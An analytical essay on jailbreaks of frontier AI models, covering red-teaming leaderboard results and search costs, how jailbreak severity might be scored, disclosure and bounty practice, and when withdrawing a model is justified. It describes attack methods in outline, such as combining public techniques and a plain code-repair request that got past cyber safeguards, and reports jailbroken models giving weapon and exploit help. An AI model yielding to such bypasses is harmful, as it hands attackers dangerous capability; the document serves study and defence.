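Most attackers lack UK AISI's resources. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four flagship models to find out what someone could do with well-known tricks and a small budget. The team collected 67 common jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

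The team tried each combination on a few harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It then tried only the more successful combinations on larger sets. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
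|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap is too large to be an accident of scoring. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in at least one field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports that random search would find a universal jailbreak for cyber requests alone for about $24. Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 fixed the biological weaknesses of Grok 4.3 but did as badly or worse in the other four fields.

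FAR.AI's zeros may overstate how secure the models are. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, yet UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 around the end of June, although UK AISI had needed only six hours to find one in April. Later repairs may explain part of the difference, but the kind of attack matters too. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI also tested only chat answers, not long tasks with tools.

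The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. There are over 100 million valid combinations of the techniques. Even if only one in 100,000 worked on Fable, there would be about a thousand working combinations. The estimate also does not cover the version of Fable that the government took offline in June, because FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier.

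FAR.AI had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so it knew one of the two winners unusually well. That might be a reason to discount a narrow win, but it can hardly explain a difference of 385 to zero. The results support some optimism. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on such attacks for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defending against them until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

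### The newest models

Jailbreaks still work on later models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a running record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

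Attackers can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1.4%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who fails once may be using a method that always fails. A company can also ban an account long before the fiftieth attempt. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming, about three quarters of the 4,508 participants never broke any of the 26 models. The rest made all the successful attempts, which were 2.8% of the 5.7 million total.

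These figures also measure success on single attempts rather than universal jailbreaks, so a person who succeeds once may have to start again for the next question. Gray Swan's 1.4% is therefore not comparable with FAR.AI's zero.

A model can also achieve a low break rate by refusing too much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tries to correct for this in an index it launched on 1 December. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come top. The index uses common adversarial techniques, so, like FAR.AI's test, it is a better guide to how a model withstands ordinary attackers than to how it withstands the best ones.

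### What the discovery of a jailbreak proves

If expert testers can jailbreak practically every model, we learn very little about Fable from the news that someone has jailbroken it, because that news would be almost equally likely whether its safeguards were the best in the industry or the worst. How much money or time the jailbreak took is much more informative. A universal jailbreak that takes $58 to find is what we would expect from a badly defended model, while one that takes a government team two days is roughly what we would expect from a well-defended one. Breadth also matters, because a technique that works once on a mild request is a much smaller failure than one that works on requests across a whole field.

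By this argument, a jailbreak shows that a model is defective only if the jailbreak takes less effort, or works on more kinds of requests, than a competent developer should have allowed. CNAS similarly argues that nobody should be surprised by jailbreaks and that the risk each one poses is what matters.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model, and Anthropic says its safeguards made it fit for general release. A developer that releases a model on those grounds is relying on the safeguards to protect the public, so it can't very well answer a breach by pointing out that all safeguards get breached. If that is true, the developer knew it before the release, and it is as much a reason for not releasing the model as for staying calm after a breach.

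The reply is right that Anthropic has to answer for the risk it took on. But Anthropic's plan for keeping Fable safe allowed for jailbreaks. It predicted many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones. It relied on serious jailbreaks being slow and expensive to find, on its other defences limiting the damage, and on its own testers and partners finding the worst ones first. A bypass that stays within the safety margin is compatible with all of that, whereas a universal cyber jailbreak found for $58 would not be.

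The difficult cases fall in between, and UK AISI's work on Fable is one of them. Two days is a long time for a hobbyist but very little for a foreign intelligence service, which is one of the attackers that officials were worried about. A jailbreak's breadth can also be a misleading measure of its danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by a FAR.AI researcher, warns that a limited jailbreak is still dangerous if it is aimed at a high-risk field. A technique that obtained only one answer would be narrow, but it could do grave harm if that answer were the missing step in making a weapon.

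### The demand that Fable block every jailbreak

WIRED reported in June that the White House wanted Fable to block all jailbreaks. No developer could meet that demand if it is taken literally. As CNAS explains, a model learns the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from them to everything people might type. Better training makes the remaining gaps harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues, who built some of the strongest defences on record, also write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

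A developer also could not prove that a model was immune to jailbreaks, because no amount of testing can rule out one that hasn't been found. An official who insisted on such proof could keep any model off the market indefinitely, and a government that applied the rule evenly would have had to withdraw GPT-5.5 too. A developer could come close to making Fable immune by having it refuse anything that looked like programming or security work, but few people would then want to use it for either.

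Officials may have meant something more reasonable, such as blocking every reported jailbreak. Either way, they accepted less than complete resistance when they lifted the controls on 30 June. That same day, Anthropic publicly repeated that full robustness was probably impossible.

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that developers can meet. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of common attacks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. FAR.AI treats a failure as proof that the developer has neglected defences its competitors already use, though it doesn't treat a pass as proof of security. In July, Fable 5 withstood all of those attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The June order had not applied to the companies that make those two models.

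## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and by whom?

The company that makes a model usually judges how severe a jailbreak of it is, often by criteria that outsiders cannot see. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had no common scale for the Amazon finding, so officials could treat it as a national security risk while Anthropic could call it minor. Several organisations have proposed scales, and they agree on most of the factors that should count. They have made less progress on what to compare a jailbreak with and whom to trust with the scoring.

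### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity in early July 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners were helping to write it. Anthropic and its partners based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that vendors, security teams and regulators can discuss them in the same terms.

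The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 goes to a jailbreak that does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
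- **Breadth** is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

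The assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is.

The assessor may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is so dangerous that it needs its own response. They might also raise it because the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

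The ban on lowering a level is sensible, since a developer that wants its model to look safe has an incentive to argue for a lower one. But the ban doesn't stop a developer from scoring the capability gain at zero, which immediately produces the lowest level and leaves nothing to lower. The draft also doesn't make clear whether an assessor can still raise a level after the scoring has stopped at zero.

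Adding the scores is also a rough way to measure risk. A technique that gives an attacker almost nothing can still score points for being easy and public. The zero rule excludes the most absurd of these cases, but it no longer applies once the capability gain reaches 1.

### Why the same jailbreak can be grave or trivial

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing has no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

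Comparing a jailbroken model with other available tools is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to respond, because nobody becomes safer when a model withholds what a free scanner reports. But a severity score goes out of date as other tools change, so to be useful later it needs a date and a list of the tools used in the comparison.

Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It considers discovering a vulnerability high-risk, and aims to block it, if other widely available models can't find the same one. If other models or tools can already find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers looking for it low-risk and expects to allow many such requests. A classifier can hardly predict from a request which kind of vulnerability the model will find, which helps explain why Anthropic also blocks so much low-risk work.

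### Scoring the Amazon report

The scale did not exist when Amazon reported its finding, but there is enough public evidence to attempt a score.

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Eight other models reproduced the one exploit, but nobody has published a test on harder software | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, and possibly 4 if officials were right |
| Breadth | Fable found several vulnerabilities, all through requests to repair code | Above zero, but probably low |
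| Ease of weaponisation | The wording takes no skill, but the researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts | Medium to high |
| Discoverability | Amazon reported the technique privately, and it became public within days | Debatable at first, and full marks since |

Anthropic (2026) described the finding as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work and exposed no cyber ability unique to Mythos. If so, the capability gain is zero, scoring stops there, and the report is rated CJS-0. If officials were right that the same wording could unlock abilities that no other public model has, the capability gain could reach 4. The other three axes would then count, and the jailbreak would probably score near the top of the scale because the technique is easy to use and now public.

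This disagreement is about whether to score what the Amazon researchers obtained or what their technique could obtain. In the Log4Shell example, the score is for a particular output, and by that method Anthropic's score of zero looks right. But the company also writes that it would not want attackers to have a jailbreak that let Fable reliably find types of vulnerabilities no other model can find. Whether the researchers' technique is such a jailbreak depends on what "fix this code" would get from Fable on harder software, and no published test covers this.

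Until someone publishes such a test, the right entry for capability gain is "unknown", which a numeric scale doesn't allow. A zero ends the scoring, and the scale doesn't show whether that zero came from a thorough test or from one on easy material.

Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable to block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. The safeguards therefore failed when they let this exploit through, even if it gave attackers nothing new. A regulator who saw only "CJS-0" would not learn of that failure.

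Publicity also changed the score. While Amazon kept the technique confidential, it could have scored 0 for discoverability, although the wording is so ordinary that an assessor might have treated it as already public. During the argument over how dangerous the jailbreak was, Anthropic described the technique in its statement of 12 June and the press then printed the wording, which made the jailbreak easier for attackers to find.

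### Other proposed scales

On 26 June, shortly before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed four axes for judging severity. Universality roughly matches Anthropic's breadth, and "unlocks" (how dangerous the unlocked material is, and whether people could get it elsewhere) roughly matches its capability gain. Diffusion is close to Anthropic's discoverability, but CNAS also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt that anyone can paste.

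The remaining axis, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth would have helped to describe UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable, which worked on single questions and multi-step tasks but never produced a complete attack. The Amazon technique would score low on depth because the researchers did much of the later work by hand.

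CNAS does not include the effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into an attack. It also gives no numbers and no rule for combining the axes, so two assessors could agree on all four and still disagree about overall severity. But its axes apply to any field, while Anthropic's cover only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that helped someone grow a dangerous pathogen would have no CJS score.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira's list of criteria does not include depth or discoverability, though ease of deployment might cover some of what Anthropic means by discoverability.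 The Forum's scale may have a better chance of wide use than Anthropic's draft, because OpenAI belongs to the Forum but is not among the companies named as helping with the draft.

Unlike Anthropic and CNAS, the bug-bounty programme 0DIN gives a separate score for the number of models a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique that breaks ten models as much more serious than one that breaks a single model. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that affects more models can score lower, because the score falls when other models offer the same help.

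### The moving baseline

Capability gain is always measured against other tools, and those tools keep improving. Suppose that each new model, once jailbroken, lets an attacker do 20% more than the best tools already available. Assessors would record only a small gain each time, so no single jailbreak would look serious, but after four such releases attackers could do about twice as much as before.

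The industry knew of this problem before the Fable dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warned that risk may gradually increase when the baseline moves, and called the choice of baseline an open question.

A fixed baseline, by contrast, goes out of date. Measured against the tools of December 2021, a great many jailbreaks of current models would count as severe, including some that provide only what people can also get from a free download. A government that acted on such scores would restrict models without making attacks much harder.

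The right baseline depends on the decision. Officials need to know what a model adds to the tools attackers already have when deciding whether to restrict it, but they need to know how much attackers can do in total when deciding how strongly to defend hospitals or power stations. An assessor could report both, but neither Anthropic nor CNAS proposes this.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against current tools also gives developers awkward incentives. Jailbreaks of the strongest model score highest because nothing else matches it. A company that catches up six months later can say the ability is already available. If a developer released a model as capable as Fable with hardly any safeguards, every later jailbreak of Fable would score lower.

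The severity score also depends on whether the baseline includes other jailbroken models, which Anthropic's draft does not make clear. In its retest, the company relied on what other models would do without a bypass. If jailbroken models count as well, the baseline includes the help any attacker can already get from Grok 4.5 with FAR.AI's $58 jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that worked on all the leading models could then score zero on each of them, since the others would offer the same help. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". That may describe the risk to the public well, but using it as a scoring rule would leave every other developer's failures out of the score.

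A score that leaves out jailbroken models will exaggerate what a jailbreak of Fable adds, because an attacker can also use a jailbroken Grok. The least misleading option is probably to score each jailbreak against models working normally, and to state separately what attackers can get from other jailbroken models.

### What a single score misses

A cyberattack usually takes several steps, and an attacker can use a different prompt or model for each. One prompt might find a flaw, a second might produce the exploit, and another company's model might write the rest of the attack, so each jailbreak could score low by itself.

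Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the level in such a case, but the assessor has to know about the other findings. Anthropic knows what researchers have told it about Claude, but it may never hear about a partial jailbreak of a competitor's model that would supply the missing step.

The consequences also depend on where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's live systems. The same technique could embarrass the company using the chatbot but shut down the company using the autonomous model. Anthropic's axes do not cover what a jailbroken model can access, and the model's developer often won't have that information.

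Experience in software security is a reason not to rely on severity scores alone. For years US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for repairing software. Yet Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by their CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. The score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but attackers exploit only some flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Organisations that use it can get the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work.

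Anthropic's scale is better than CVSS in one respect, because it considers ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which give some indication of whether anyone will use a jailbreak. But both ratings are an assessor's predictions, and researchers could check them only with records of the jailbreaks that criminals actually use. Much of that evidence is in developers' private logs.

### Developers grade themselves

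Most of these scores depend on judgement, and the person judging usually works for the company whose model failed. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue that this leads developers to understate severity. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside red-teaming, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Companies also use different, often secret criteria, so one may treat a finding as an emergency when another would consider it minor.

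Gleave's own experience supports part of this. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and he has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. A developer that disputes a severity rating may be right, but nobody else can tell without a common scale or an outside judge.

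Independent assessment is rare more generally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a D-.

Some other groups have reasons to exaggerate a jailbreak's severity, so having them grade it would replace one bias with another. A researcher can expect more attention, and perhaps more money, for a severe jailbreak than for a trivial one. A competitor benefits if a rival looks careless. Officials who have already restricted a model would like the jailbreak to have been serious.

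Resilient Cyber would rather see an established standards group own the scale. It favours OWASP, which is best known for its lists of common security risks and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author has a stake in that project as a founding member. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have a stake, since their staff are among the founding members, but the other members include people from the NSA, banks and universities, and no developer controls the result.

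### How researchers report jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings for grading against criteria they have not seen.

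Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, run on the platform HackerOne, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference in openness reflects outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government's order. The timing is consistent with that, but a company might also reasonably want more secrecy about biological weapons.

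Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting vulnerabilities. Google believes jailbreaks need long-term work by people in several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products for reports. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no way to describe a technique and got no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

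Researchers also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection companies promise people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew of a danger could help a victim prove negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill to limit it. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI wanted less liability, but it is weak evidence that any developer has left a report unanswered out of fear of lawsuits. Someone waiting for a reply couldn't tell whether the developer feared a lawsuit, was understaffed, or had an inbox full of worthless claims.

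### Confidentiality agreements

A new jailbreak should be kept secret until the developer has a fix, because publishing it earlier would give it to attackers. The confidentiality agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic go further than this. OpenAI's covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, and participants in Anthropic's weapons programme may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent.

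A researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement when reporting a jailbreak to one company may be unable to warn other companies whose models are vulnerable to the same technique. Governments may not hear of it either. Some researchers won't sign, and they publish their findings on social media instead, which secrecy was supposed to prevent. Anthropic has warned that without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak, someone might sell it to criminals.

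Developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with one another, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Only members receive the information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing it can help them repair their models, but the public does not learn from this exchange how often safeguards fail.

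Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but could inform governments and other affected developers immediately. After a fix or a set period, they could describe their work publicly in general terms. Developers would publish their grading criteria and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

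### The clearing house

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports throughout the year, check who is submitting them and grade every jailbreak on the same scale. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period for repairs. It would then help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty from money the developers contributed. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

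Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. It takes reports, coordinates repairs among the affected companies and publishes advisories when the repairs are out. After long disputes, researchers and companies reached a compromise in which researchers give companies a few months to act, but no company can keep a finding secret forever. When such arrangements fail, people publish anyway, as an independent researcher recently did with six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products.

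The comparison with software is good but imperfect. Jailbreaks are in one way easier to handle, because the developer of a hosted model can protect every user by changing its own servers, while a software company has to wait for millions of customers to install an update. The period of secrecy could therefore often be shorter for jailbreaks.

A software update can remove a flaw, but a new classifier usually makes a technique fail more often without eliminating its variants, so publishing the technique after the repair may still help attackers. The same technique may also work on open-weight models, whose developers cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to keep full prompts secret would reduce this danger, but the less researchers publish, the harder it is for others to check the severity score.

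A clearing house would have its own problems. It would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would want to steal. It would depend on developers for bounty money and for help in writing its criteria. If a jailbreak also worked on Chinese models, it would have to decide whether to warn their developers. Gleave runs an organisation whose business is testing models, and a system that relied more on outside testers might well bring it work. These are not strong objections to the proposal, because letting developers grade themselves in private is worse on most of these counts.

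In the Fable case, an independent grade of the jailbreak's severity would probably have been more useful than a new way of reaching officials. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government, who could act on the finding. They lacked a neutral assessor who could repeat the test, try it on harder software and tell both sides what the technique added. A clearing house would have needed time and access to Fable and Mythos to do that, but the government issued its order about a day after Jassy's call.

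A small version already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Developers don't have to take part, and the tool will be of little use for jailbreaks if they decline.

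## When is the risk large enough to restrict access?

Restricting access to a model makes sense when the harm it prevents exceeds the value it destroys, and when no less disruptive measure would prevent most of the same harm. Even an agreed severity score would not be enough to decide this, because a severe jailbreak may have an easy fix. Withdrawing a model will often not meet these conditions, but some jailbreaks would justify it.

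### The case for taking a model offline

Suppose a developer builds a model that could help an unskilled person break into a hospital's network. The developer decides that the model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, so it adds them and puts the model on sale. Someone then finds a prompt that gets past all of them. Even though the safeguards worked before, the developer is now selling the model without effective safeguards, which it had decided was too dangerous.

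Leaving a dangerous model online can also do more lasting harm than withdrawing a model unnecessarily. If officials withdraw a model unnecessarily, its customers lose access for some weeks and then get it back, as Fable 5's customers did after 19 days. If officials leave a dangerous model online, an attacker may use it to publish medical records or shut down equipment that keeps patients alive. Switching the model off afterwards can't make the records secret again or undo the harm to patients, and attackers will still know about any software flaws they used it to find.

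A pause also gives the developer time to train a new classifier while nobody is using the bypass, and gives software makers time to repair flaws before more people learn how to find them. Fable's fix took more than two weeks, which is a long time to leave a really dangerous bypass open.

This is a good argument, but it applies in full only when the safeguards have failed completely or nearly so. Someone who gets past a classifier may still face refusals, monitoring and an account ban. Refusal training can also fail only partly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure to refuse the other 8.5% is a weakness, but its refusal training still provides some protection.

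### What a model can do without its safeguards

UK AISI's tests show how much could depend on those safeguards. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, compromised its hardest range in every run they completed (12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

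The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges but planted none in this one, so the models had to find their own way through. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before on its ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

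Progress has been very fast, so an estimate of what attackers could do with an unguarded model may be out of date within months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that UK AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. UK AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to last much longer than it did.

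Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. This error weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside. It matters less for evidence about what the models can do once inside, because real attackers often get a foothold by tricking an employee.

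UK AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it believes the models can do more than this test showed. It also says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical, the top level of the company's scale for cyber capability. One way to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

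Members of the public cannot simply repeat UK AISI's experiment, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version UK AISI tested and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. To get the same access as UK AISI's testers, an attacker would need a jailbreak that defeats nearly all of those safeguards throughout a task lasting many hours.

### A rule for comparing harm with loss

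Whether a restriction is worth it depends on four quantities, which give its daily benefit when multiplied together:

daily benefit = a × u × h × e

Here a is the number of attackers who use the bypass each day, and u is the capability gain, or how much the bypass raises an attacker's chance of success above what the best substitute would give. h is the harm from each successful attack, and e is the share of the extra harm that the restriction stops. The restriction is worthwhile if its daily benefit is greater than the value honest users lose each day.

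The availability of other models should be counted in u. If an attacker could do equally well with another model, u is zero for that attacker and the bypass causes no extra harm. Lowering e as well because attackers can switch models would count the same effect twice. e should be lowered only for other reasons, such as attackers continuing to use the bypass through borrowed accounts.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each day 20 attackers use a bypass, which raises each one's chance of success by 5 percentage points. That adds an average of one successful attack a day, and each success does $2 million of damage. If withdrawing the model prevents half of this damage, it saves $1 million a day. But it also costs honest users $3 million a day, so it does more harm than good.

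| Response (invented numbers) | a | u | h | e | Daily benefit | Daily value lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, small capability gain | 20 | 0.05 | $2 million | 0.5 | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million worse |
| Withdrawal, large capability gain | 20 | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.5 | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million better |
| Targeted fix, small capability gain | 20 | 0.05 | $2 million | 0.9 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | $1.6 million better |
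| Targeted fix, large capability gain | 20 | 0.5 | $2 million | 0.9 | $18 million | $0.2 million | $17.8 million better |

The answer on withdrawal reverses at the break-even point of u = 0.15, so it is different at 0.05 and at 0.5. Anthropic and the government could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak, because Anthropic's retest implied that u was about zero and officials feared it was large.

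A withdrawal is assumed to stop only half of the extra harm because attackers who have already collected a list of flaws can go on exploiting them after the model is offline. The answer for the small capability gain doesn't depend on this assumption. Even a withdrawal that stopped all the extra harm would prevent only $2 million of damage a day, at a cost of $3 million.

The targeted fix is better than withdrawal whether the capability gain is small or large, so the case for withdrawal is strongest before the fix exists. During that period, each day offline is worth $7 million if the gain is large, or $133 million over 19 days. If the gain is small, 19 days offline would waste $38 million. Once the fix is working, the case for staying offline mostly disappears, because even with a large gain the remaining extra harm is only $2 million a day, less than the $3 million a day that withdrawal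 costs.

That conclusion depends on the fix still working when attackers reword their requests. But when the capability gain is large, withdrawal would be the better choice in this example only if the fix stopped less than 36% of the extra harm.

Honest users can switch to substitutes too, so the $3 million should include only what they lose after switching. If a model is barely better than its rivals, attackers gain little from it and customers lose little when it goes offline. The attackers' gain and the customers' loss need not be equal, since most customers of a general model use it for purposes unrelated to security.

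### How much a jailbreak adds depends on the target

The capability gain, u, is usually the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, and it can vary for the same jailbreak. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and Astra always did, so an attacker whose next-best option was Sol would have gained almost all of their capability on the range from an unguarded Astra. UK AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the range, so a closer substitute may exist.

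Other tests show a smaller gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, reports how well the same two OpenAI models found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges to Sol's 14%, 30% of the medium ones to Sol's 15%, and 39% of the hard ones to Sol's 17%. Neither solved any of the most difficult, "Elite" challenges. If these results carried over to real attacks, u would be between 0.15 and 0.49 for most targets and zero for the hardest.

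For many real attacks, the added risk from a jailbreak is probably much lower, because an attacker who can already break into a neglected network with a free model gains little from a jailbroken flagship model. The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, using hacking software together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

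Organisations tend to put their strongest defences around the targets where a failure would do most damage, so u may be highest where h is highest. If so, multiplying the average u by the average h underestimates the risk. Suppose that half of the 20 attackers choose neglected targets, where u is zero and a success does $1 million of damage. The other half choose well-defended targets, where u is 0.1 and a success does $3 million of damage. The averages are still 0.05 and $2 million, which suggests $2 million of extra harm a day. The true figure is $3 million, all of it from the well-defended targets. An assessor should therefore calculate the extra harm for each group separately and add the results.

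### Rare catastrophes

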